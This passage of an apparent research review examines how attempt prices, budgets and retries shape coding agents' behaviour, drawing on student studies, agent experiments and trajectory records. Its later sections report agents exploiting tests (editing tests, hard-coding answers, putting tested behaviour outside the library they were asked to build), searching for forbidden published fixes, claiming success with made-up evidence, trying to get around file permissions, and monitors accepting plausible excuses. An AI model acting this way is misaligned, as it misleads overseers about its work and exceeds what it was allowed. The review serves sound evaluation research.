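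Students on the new policy said they tested and reviewed their code more, though some found this stressful or a waste of time. Before the semester started, 166 of 248 had said they would prefer the old policy. The new policy also gave extra credit for correct early submissions, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Fewer submissions also mean less feedback, which can hurt beginners. In *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025) followed 199 students in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. The students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline and did so 66 times on average. After an imperfect submission, their next score on the same task was higher 38.5% of the time if they had opened the grader's feedback and 33.8% of the time if they hadn't. Students chose whether to open the feedback, so the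 gap may partly reflect diligence. There is also no consensus on how to give feedback without making students depend on it, according to *Immediate and Scheduled Feedback* (2022).

### Agents that read a price

A student who loses marks or has to wait experiences the penalty directly and can adjust over the next few tries. An agent usually learns about a penalty from a sentence in its prompt. Ding and colleagues tested whether that sentence is enough to make an agent adjust, using the task of reading a data file of unknown format.

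A correct answer was worth 1 point, multiplied by one factor for each test of a format feature and another for each run of the code. Suppose that a test leaves 81% of the reward and that the likeliest option for each of the three features is right 67% of the time, the average in this experiment. At the lowest relative price for running code, a run leaves 90% of the reward. Testing all three features and then running the code is worth

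0.81³ × 0.9 = 0.48.

Running the code with the likeliest options first, and testing only if that fails, is worth

0.67³ × 0.9 + (1 − 0.67³) × 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.57.

The agent should therefore guess first. But at the highest relative penalty, where a run leaves only 43% of the reward, testing first is worth 0.23 and guessing first 0.20, so the agent should test first.

The small model Qwen3-8B didn't switch strategies. In every task and at every discount level, it tested at least one feature before running any code. Reinforcement learning on 1,400 tasks with the discounted reward cut the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13, but the model never learned to try the code first. This is the opposite of what the claim about low-penalty attempts predicts, because the model kept checking even when guessing was sensible and a wrong guess would have reduced the reward only slightly.

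Adding estimated odds for each file format to the prompt changed the model's behavior. It then sometimes ran the code first, but less often when running code was relatively expensive.

The same happened in the researchers' version of the Pandora's box problem, with three boxes and a reward that shrank with each check. The model followed the best policy in 23% of cases without the odds for each box, and in 94% with them. Some of that difference is expected, since nobody can work out the best policy without knowing the odds. But the model also needed step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers switched that off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of cases, even with the odds.

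People in the puzzle experiments planned more even though nobody gave them odds or a formula. An agent therefore won't necessarily become more careful when its prompt mentions a higher price, or more careless when the price falls.

### Stronger models with a limited budget

Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the models in current coding agents. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested stronger models on a problem about saving a budget for later. An agent sees 60 items of eight types, one at a time. It may choose three types to keep, and it earns a point for each item of those types from then on. Three types are common and five are rare, but the agent doesn't know which, so it can benefit from waiting until a type appears again before choosing it.

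The items were coloured balls in the abstract version and mathematics problems in the others. In the last two versions, the agent had to write code to keep a type. The table shows how often the agent used part of its budget on a type the first time it appeared.

| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required, never checked | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
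| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models used their budget slowly in the ball task but almost immediately when they had to write working scripts. In the ball task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was still gathering information. On the first problem of the script task, it wrote that it would create a script for that type of problem.

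Wang and Xu calculate that an agent that has no information about how often each type occurs should average 37.0 points if it waits for a second appearance and 36.7 if it doesn't, so spending early is only slightly worse. The gap was much larger on the sequences they used (43.0 against 34.6), partly because they made sure that a rare type appeared among the first three items. The stronger evidence is that the same models waited in one setting and not in the other, even though the sequences were the same. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them more likely to spend early.

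Wang and Xu also varied a stated price, charging agents between 0 and 24 points to keep a type, depending on the session. At the highest price, keeping even a common type would usually lose points, since common types appeared only about 13 to 23 times. The agents took the price into account in the ball game but ignored the same price when they had to write code. This experiment is about building reusable tools, so it doesn't directly measure retries.

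### Telling an agent how many attempts it can afford

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on retries in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They gave qwen3-coder-30B, an open model, 136 short Python programs to repair. The model submitted a complete program, received the number of hidden tests it had passed, and tried again. In some runs, the harness stopped the model after 1,532 tokens, enough for about two typical attempts. They also varied whether the prompt stated this budget.

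Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so some prompts contained a neutral sentence of similar length as a control. It said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
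| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling capped agents their budget made no clear difference to their success compared with adding a neutral sentence. The change was −2.8 points, with a margin of error from −6.2 to +0.7. Compared with no added sentence, stating the budget raised success by 4.4 points and the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2, so without the neutral control, stating the budget would have seemed to help. A running count of the remaining tokens and an instruction to plan within the budget also made no clear difference.

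Nabi and colleagues didn't measure how carefully the agent diagnosed each bug, but a second set of runs gives indirect evidence, because its cap allowed only about one attempt. If knowing the cap had made the agent more careful, its first program should have been correct more often. It solved 57.4% of the tasks when it knew the budget and 61.5% with the neutral sentence. However, each reply was limited to 512 tokens, including the program, so the agent had little room to think harder even if the budget gave it a reason to.

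Agents based on newer models may react more strongly when submissions are scarce. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) asked agents to invent watermarks, hidden statistical signals that identify text as AI-written. The agents could test their ideas locally without limit, but they had a limited number of submissions to a private grader.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra had 11 submissions. The first agent used ten of them in about four hours on one design and its variants. With one left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new designs locally before submitting anything. In another run, Claude Opus 5 used its first four submissions on a single design. The researchers then told each new agent that it had only one submission, and the next 12 submissions were all distinct designs.

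This resembles how students tested their own code when they had reason to submit less often, and it fits the idea that an agent will do more work before submitting if its submissions are limited but its work isn't. But there were only two runs, and the agents with one submission always came later. They could see the earlier results, and each started with a fresh context, so they might have tried something new even with submissions to spare. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign the number of submissions to agents that start from the same point.

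### Habits from training

The rewards and penalties used in training can also affect an agent's strategy, and Wang and Xu suspect that this explains their results. Training for programming usually consists of unrelated problems, each with its own reward, so a model gains nothing by saving some of its budget for the next one. Some training also penalises long answers, which favours solving the current problem as directly as possible. Wang and Xu didn't test this explanation, and the companies behind the strongest models don't publish enough detail about their training to check it.

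Training taught one model to save its budget in one kind of game, but not in a different kind of task. After practice on the ball game, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B spent its budget on first appearances 6% of the time, down from 74%. It was just as patient when the items were coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver. But when they were mathematics problems, the trained model was no more patient than the original, even though it didn't have to write any code. The students' caution, by contrast, did carry over to a second puzzle.

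Ding and colleagues trained a single model on tasks with several different prices, so their experiment can't show the effect of training at a consistently low price. A direct test would train one copy of a model with free attempts and another with expensive attempts, then give both the same tasks at the same price. If the first copy guessed more and read less, cheap attempts in training would be a cause of trial and error, even if both copies ignored the price in their prompts.

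### Limits set by designers

People who build and run agents can respond to a price even when the agents don't. They decide how many attempts a harness makes and when it stops, and the number of attempts affects results whether or not a person would call the agent's strategy careless. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the two-attempt cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Much of the token saving came from cutting hopeless runs short, since a quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

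The extra attempts were cheap compared with human labour, even though capping them gave a twelvefold saving. Removing the cap used about 9,500 more tokens per run and solved 20 more tasks per hundred, or about 47,000 tokens for each additional solved task. Even at $40 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost less than $2, equivalent to about a minute and a half of a developer's time at $80 an hour. Some of the extra solutions could be false passes, because the same tests guided the retries and determined whether the task counted as solved.

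The best cap is less clear, because the value of a second attempt evidently depends on the tasks. On a separate set of 18 small programs, the agent solved 63.0% of tasks with a cap of one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. On the larger set, however, it solved slightly more with a cap of one than with a cap of two (57.4% against 53.5%, with no added sentence).

Designers can also estimate the cost of retries from records of past attempts. *The Retry Tax* (2026) uses records of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each attempted ten times by each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature setting. It argues that retrying without changes can raise the cost per completed task. Such records can help a designer choose how many attempts to pay for, but they can't show whether the agents would have worked differently at another price.

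When attempts become cheaper, a designer may raise the limit from two attempts to ten. The agent's records will then contain more failed attempts, even if the agent reads as much code and thinks as carefully in each attempt as before.

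## What records of coding agents show

A run with many failed tests can come from a careless agent or a hard task. An experiment can separate the two by changing one condition at a time. Researchers who work from existing records can't do that, but they can study thousands of runs and see how agents behave when nobody has told them to guess or diagnose.

### Turning trajectories into data

To compare thousands of trajectories, researchers reduce each step to a label. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses 13 labels, some of which combine the agent's action with its result. For example, a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different labels, as do passing and failing test runs. Fixed text-matching rules assign the labels, turning a long record into a short sequence that a program can count. The labels don't capture the agent's reasons, so two edits in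 a row to the same file look the same whether the agent was guessing or fixing a typo.

Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combine 8 kinds of agent software with 14 language models. They could compare different agents on the same task because nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once.

### Why long runs seem to fail

For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the agents that succeeded took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6). The longer failed runs are therefore not clear evidence that agents flail when they are failing.

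Both results can be true. Suppose a weak agent solves an easy task in 20 steps and fails a hard one after 50, while a strong agent solves them in 30 and 60 steps. The weak agent's failed run is longer than its successful one, but on the hard task, the strong agent's successful run is longer than the weak agent's failed run. Hard tasks lengthen every agent's runs, and the better agents in this sample tended to take more steps. Neither comparison shows that a longer run causes success or failure.

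The number of actions in a run reveals little about how the agent worked or whether it succeeded, as two runs of the same software, SWE-agent, on one Django bug show. The bug made a number-formatting function lose precision, and the real fix changes one line. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task, taking 37 actions in total. With GPT-4, the agent took 36 actions. It found the right file but then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

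The GPT-4 run is one of the clearest cases of trial and error in these records, but much of the trouble was in writing valid code, and we can't tell from the labels whether the model had understood the bug. GPT-4 is also about two years older than Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Reading before editing

Agents that took longer to make their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Agents that used more of their first ten steps for edits tended to solve fewer (−0.78). Agents that did more checking also tended to solve more (0.50), although Trae, an agent running the Doubao model, solved 78.5% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps used for checks.

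These correlations fit the view that agents do better by understanding a problem than by guessing, but they don't establish it. Comparing agents on the same task controls for difficulty but not for differences between models. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9 and solved more than 78%. The newer model would probably have done far better even if it had started editing at once. Mehtiyev and Assunção find that the model matters more than the software around it. The experiment in which a ban on running code barely lowered success is another reason to suspect that heavy checking is partly a sign of a good model rather than a cause of its success.

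An agent that reads for a long time may be working out the problem or may be lost. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) checked 2,500 runs for "search loops", stretches of at least ten searches or file reads with no edit or test in between. They found them in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Search loops were also about twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest (67.6% against 34.2%), so difficulty may explain much of the gap between failed and successful runs.

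**Agents behaved similarly on small and large tasks.** Mehtiyev and Assunção compared six agents across tasks whose real fixes ranged from small to large. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet always made its first edit around the tenth step. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on checks regardless of the size of the fix, while weak agents spent 12–19%. A sensible policy would vary more, with quick attempts where they are likely to work and more investigation elsewhere.

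The size of the real fix is only a rough guide to difficulty. None of the 19 agents solved a group of twelve tasks whose fixes change eight lines or fewer. In one of them, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens, and doubles it again each time a user saves and reloads the figure. The real fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent understood that the resolution was doubling, but spent its 61 steps trying to stop this in four display files.

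The best agent found the right file in all twelve tasks, but in ten of them it misjudged where or how broadly to make the change. These agents read the code but did not understand it well enough.

### Rerunning a test that cannot change

Running the same test again without changing the code is the behaviour that looks most like mindless retrying. Hu and colleagues searched for it in 1,200 trajectories from four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks. They split each trajectory at every new edit. Within each segment, they treated the last run of each test as possibly useful and counted the earlier runs as repeats.

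Repeats occurred in 50% of tasks with Claude Code and in 83% with Mini-SWE-Agent running MiniMax-M3. They accounted for only about 0.8% of the cost of a task for Claude Code and between 3.2% and 5.4% for the other three combinations of agent and model.

The causes are more informative than the count. Hu and colleagues describe three:

- **The agent doesn't know how the project runs its tests.** In the Django run with eight identical failures, Claude Code was using the standard test command, but Django's own test suite needs a special script. Once the agent found the script, all 31 tests passed.
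- **The agent has lost part of the output.** On a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, MiniMax-M3 ran one test eight times, filtering the output differently each time to find an error message. It finally set its own changes aside, ran the test again and discovered that the failure came from the Python version.
- **The agent can't decide what to do.** On another Django task, the only failing test checked the old behaviour that the task asked to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this but hesitated to change the test. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, without a new edit, until it ran out of steps.

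The first two are attempts to get missing information, and a person in the same position might also rerun the test. Only the third is repetition without a purpose, and even then the agent's diagnosis was correct. Hu and colleagues don't report how many repeats had each cause, but between 48% and 73% of repeats came immediately after the previous run of the same test, which fits missing information better than long indecision.

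Instructions can also change how often agents repeat tests. Hu and colleagues gave agents seven general instructions, including to learn how the project runs its tests, keep the output, and rerun a test only after a change or to get new evidence. With Mini-SWE-Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeats fell by 39% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-bench Pro, with no clear change in the share of tasks solved. But Claude Code's repeats rose by 46% on SWE-bench Pro, and these counts vary a lot from run to run. Prices stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the changes.

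### Lucky passes

An agent can also work badly and still pass. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lucky pass" for a run that passes the tests after going in circles, blindly repeating failed actions, skipping checks, or exploring, editing and testing in a confused order.

One study examined eight models in the OpenHands software on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A program labelled every step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping in light of earlier steps. For example, reading a file counts as verification if the agent has already edited it. For each of 47 tasks, the program merged several successful runs into a branching map of known routes to a solution. It then scored other runs from 0 to 100, according to how much of a known route they covered and how orderly they were. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47 and counted as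 lucky.

The step labels are reliable. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and agreed 96% of the time, and the program matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. The evidence for the verdicts on whole runs is weaker. In a test of a related score, a passing run scored higher than a failing one about 77% of the time. This shows that the score measures something relevant to success, but it doesn't show that a person would call a low-scoring pass lucky.

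The cut-off is also partly arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues chose it for the related score because it best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, then applied it to a score with a different formula. The 10.7% is therefore best read as the share of passes that look unusual by this method.

Sorting the lucky passes by type gives a more useful number.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Share of all passing runs |
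|---|---|---|
| Repeated, disorderly attempts until one passed | 42 | 3.7% |
| Partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 | 3.6% |
| Short run with no check | 19 | 1.7% |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | 1.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 0.4% |

Only the top row describes trial and error. The partial fixes may be false passes, in which case the tests are at fault as much as the agent's strategy. The unusual but valid approaches aren't lucky in any ordinary sense.

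### Carrying on after the evidence is in

An agent that guesses should at least stop when it learns that guessing can't work. To test whether agents do, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) planted obstacles in 102 otherwise solvable repair tasks. Their 19,371 trajectories come from an experiment, so they support firmer conclusions than records of ordinary use.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files it had no permission to change. By step 5, the system had refused its edit, shown that the administrator owned the files, and refused a request to change the permissions. At that point, only a person could help. The agent kept trying to write to the files, edited a throwaway copy, and tried to get around the restriction until it reached the 80-step limit.

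When only outside help could remove an obstacle, agents had seen enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, on average by step 7.5. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit, although the agents could stop at any time and report unverified work.

Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the calls after that point from 38.9 to 17.5 and the share of runs reaching the limit to 6.7%. Much of the persistence therefore came from how the designers had set up the task. But the tool also made some agents stop too soon. In ten runs, an agent handed the task to a person because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, when it should have tried again.

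*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. A language model drafted notes on each run, and human annotators checked them and decided every label. In a typical failed run, the agent made its decisive mistake at step 7 of 27, but the first visible sign of trouble did not appear until around step 16.

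One agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error appeared at step 23. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive mistakes to causes like this one, where the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or never checked an assumption. They attribute another 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill.

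They also recorded what agents mostly did after the point from which they never recovered.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Stopping soon afterwards | 18% | 4% |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% |

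Repeating the same approach is the behavior closest to blind trial and error. Agents that repaired the wrong problem used more steps, but they were acting on a mistaken diagnosis rather than guessing blindly. Agents may find it easier to keep acting on a wrong diagnosis when retries take little time or compute, but an agent that fails to question its diagnosis would also persist when retries take more.

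The wasted steps are obvious only in hindsight. When a separate model read the early part of each run without knowing the outcome, it detected at most 28.8% of the cases in which recovery was already impossible. Mistakes are also normal in successful runs, 71% of which included at least one that the agent recovered from. In those runs, 92% of agents responded to an error signal, compared with 37% in failed runs before recovery became impossible. Part of that gap arises because agents in failed runs often had only a step or two to respond.

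### Do stronger models guess less?

Blind trial and error occurs in these records but is far from typical. It accounts for about 4% of the passing runs in one dataset and is the main late behaviour in 15% of the failed runs in another. Missing information, unchecked assumptions and wrong diagnoses are more common problems. None of the studies varied the price of an attempt, so they can't show that cheap retries caused even the blind repetition.

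Newer models seem to guess repeatedly less often. Sahoo and colleagues found that most of the disorderly passes came from GPT-4.1, which also had the highest overall rate of lucky passes (23.2%). But some newer models still had high rates of lucky passes. The rate rose from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.7% for its successor, Opus 4.6, which produced an unusually large share of the short runs with no check. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had rates of 19.4% and 15.3%, mostly from partial fixes. These three models took too few steps to check or finish their work, which is a different fault from guessing repeatedly.

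A model's persistence isn't closely tied to its capability either. Chen and colleagues tested models on tasks with obstacles that needed outside help. When the models had no tool for requesting help, the two GPT-5.6 models never ran to the step limit. The much weaker Qwen3-Coder models almost never reached it, because they tended to stop and submit unverified work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in at least 40% of runs.

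The rate of failed actions also depends on the software around the model. In the runs collected by Shu and colleagues, 8.0% of GPT-5.4's actions failed on a typical task in Codex, compared with 17.6% in another agent, OpenCode. A high rate can therefore come from awkward tools as well as from a model that guesses.

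## Failed attempts and deliberate exploitation of tests

More attempts can lead to more exploits in two ways. An agent may have a small, constant chance q of exploiting the grader on each attempt, so its chance of doing so at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Or an agent that has tried honestly and failed may start trying to exploit the grader instead of doing the task, so that q rises after a failure. A developer would deal with these differently, because hiding earlier failures from the agent by starting each attempt fresh should keep q from rising but doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

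To measure either effect, researchers have to separate exploits from accidental false passes, which takes a lot of time if they read every trajectory.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests so that an honest solution can't pass. In the leap-year example, an altered test might require the function to report 2023 as a leap year. Any program that passes must violate the task description, so every pass counts as an exploit.

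ImpossibleBench altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which one test expects a wrong result, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests contradict each other. For the SWE-bench tasks, ImpossibleBench kept an altered version only if both the real fix and the unrepaired code failed its tests.

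The agents could read and edit the test files, but they were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. They could submit up to ten times, and after each submission they saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but in only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, and others interfered with how the tests compared results.

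### Does failure lead to exploits?

Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with several submissions and feedback. Averaged over the models, several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the exploit rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. (The 83% may include a few exploits, because the researchers found some when they read suspicious runs on the original tasks.)

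The increase is small. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in ten submissions would be 98%, but the actual figure was 38%. Whether a run ends in an exploit therefore depends mostly on the model and the task, and an agent that doesn't exploit the tests at first seldom does so later.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after failing honestly. That could explain the extra five points, but so could the extra chances, because agents with several submissions could fail first and also had more chances. A better comparison would give one group of agents several fresh attempts and another group the same number of retries with a report of each failure. If the second group produced more exploits, failure itself would be a cause. The altered tasks would suit this experiment because nobody would have to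 judge which passes were honest.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides some evidence that models turn to cheating after honest attempts fail. Gui gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after removing the real fixes from the projects' histories and blocking the internet. The models typically began by working honestly, but once stuck, they searched for the published fix, first in the project's history and sometimes elsewhere on the machine. Nearly every model did this at least once, mostly on the hardest tasks.

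This fits the idea that agents turn to shortcuts when honest work fails, but it isn't quite evidence about retries. Gui's agents could only read files, so they never ran a test or received a failed result. Some actions that Gui counts as cheating, such as listing installed software, can also be part of an ordinary investigation.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relationship between difficulty and exploitation, as agents were more likely to exploit the altered versions of easy tasks. The two results are compatible because an altered task has no honest solution, however easy the original was, and an agent that quickly understands the code can spend more time on the test that blocks it.

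### Instructions, access to tests and a way to stop

In the main experiment, an agent that recognised a contradictory test still had to use up its turns. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly lowered success on the original tasks.

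Similarly, in the experiment with planted obstacles, a tool for requesting help stopped most of the runs that would have continued to the step limit. At least for OpenAI's models, much of the exploitation seems to come from set-ups that repeatedly prompt for another submission and accept only a pass.

Prompt wording mattered most on short problems. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed and not to bend the code to pass them. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to success on the original problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt reduced exploitation much less. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% with a looser prompt to 54% with the strict one, and Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

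Hiding the tests cut exploits to almost nothing, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they had lost useful information. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss. It worked well against Opus 4.1, whose exploits mainly involved editing tests, but it did not prevent other kinds of exploit.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the transcripts and look for exploits. They caught 86–89% of the exploits on the contest problems, but on the SWE-bench tasks Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some of the exploits they missed came with a plausible excuse. In one Django task, the agent had to make the program prefer a new setting to an outdated one, but an altered test required the opposite. The agent followed the test, and Opus 4 accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility", meaning that old configurations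 would keep working.

### Tasks with an honest solution

Most tests in real projects don't contradict the task, so an agent can usually pass them honestly. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (*EvilGenie*, 2026) measured how often agents exploit tests anyway. They used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and left the test files editable. Nine problems had faulty tests, for instance ones that accepted only one of several correct outputs. The table separates these ambiguous problems from the 145 clear ones. A partial shortcut is code that works for many of the tested inputs without solving the problem in general.

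| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: wrote expected answers into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Clear: changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Clear: partial shortcut | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous: wrote expected answers into the code | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Ambiguous: partial shortcut | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

On clear problems, each agent tried an outright exploit in at most 2.1% of cases, and some of those attempts failed the visible tests. The one agent that changed the tests had also written a correct solution. The partial shortcuts are harder to classify, because a program that handles small inputs properly and guesses on large ones could be an attempt to fool the grader or the best the agent could do in its ten minutes.

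Gabor and colleagues ran more models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common harness. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited the tests less often, on both clear and ambiguous problems. Across all developers, they saw no significant trend over time. They note that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so exploitation may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

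The researchers tentatively attribute Claude Code's high rate of exploiting tests to how often it ran them. Claude Code often made many small edits and ran the tests after them, while Gemini CLI tended to think for a long time before writing anything. Claude Code therefore had more opportunities for an exploit and more reminders that its code was failing. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of test runs, and the two agents also differ in many other ways.

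Exploits were easier to detect than in the SWE-bench experiment. GPT-5, judging the final programs, caught all the known exploits on clear problems and raised one false alarm. Contest programs are short and have a precise specification, so an exploit is harder to justify.

### Do impossible tasks exaggerate the problem?

Gabor and colleagues argue that exploits on solvable tasks are more worrying than exploits on impossible ones. Many of the exploits Zhong and colleagues counted were corrections of wrong tests. The agents had instructions not to change the tests, but a developer might welcome the corrections.

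How often agents exploit a faulty test seems to depend on the kind of fault. On the altered contest problems, with a full set of tools, GPT-5 exploited the tests in about 0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5%. On the ambiguous problems, where the test demands one valid answer out of several, their rates were 44% and 33%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to write in a correct answer than a wrong one, but nine problems are too few to establish this.

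The reply to the objection is that an impossible task measures a tendency and not how often exploits occur in daily use. GPT-5's 54% is the chance of an exploit when the tests contradict each other and the agent can't stop. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, we'd also need to know how common such tests are. Suppose that 2% of a firm's tasks have contradictory tests and that the agent exploits 54% of those and 0.7% of the rest. The overall rate would be 1.8%, and the few bad tasks would account for about 60% of it. With a stop option that lowers the 54% to 9%, the overall rate would be 0.9%. (The percentages come from different sets of tasks, so this is only an illustration.)

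Allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary tasks by three percentage points and the exploit rate on contradictory tasks by five. By the same rough reasoning, if a false pass does twice as much harm as a correct result does good, the extra submissions are worthwhile unless more than about 23% of tasks have contradictory tests. Faulty tests are common in some benchmarks, as the CodeContests problems showed, but if a quarter of a project's tasks were impossible, that would be a more urgent problem than the retry limit.

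AI developers run similar tests before they release a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the model's exploit rate on impossible coding tasks as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged exploits. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Both models are several releases behind Claude Fable 5.2, but the tendency persisted in them well after GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

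Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Its summary gives no exploit rate for coding tests, but it does report that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found the model working around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. This figure isn't comparable with the 37.5%, because it measures a different behaviour and one coding task can involve dozens of responses. It also excludes anything the monitoring missed.

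### Work that the tests can't see

An agent can also pass sound tests without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can use. They ran it nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The 222 tests could check the table's behaviour only through a demonstration page, which was supposed to call the library.

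In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161.

In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour in the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's column-resizing function was switched off. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of those tests fail.

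One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that it had finished. A prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" seemed to keep Claude from bypassing the library in all three runs, but GPT-5.5 still bypassed it in both of the runs where it used the tests.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this as exploiting a faulty grader, because every test was correct and a proper library would have passed them all. But work that lacked the main thing the user had asked for still passed, and at least one agent had aimed at what the grader checked. That comes close to an exploit by the definition used here. The experiment shows the effect of having tests to work towards but doesn't isolate the effect of failing them, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate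 how common the behaviour is.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap on 30 large tasks, ranging from building a program that reads a common data format to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For example, visible tests of a database might check sorting and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones.

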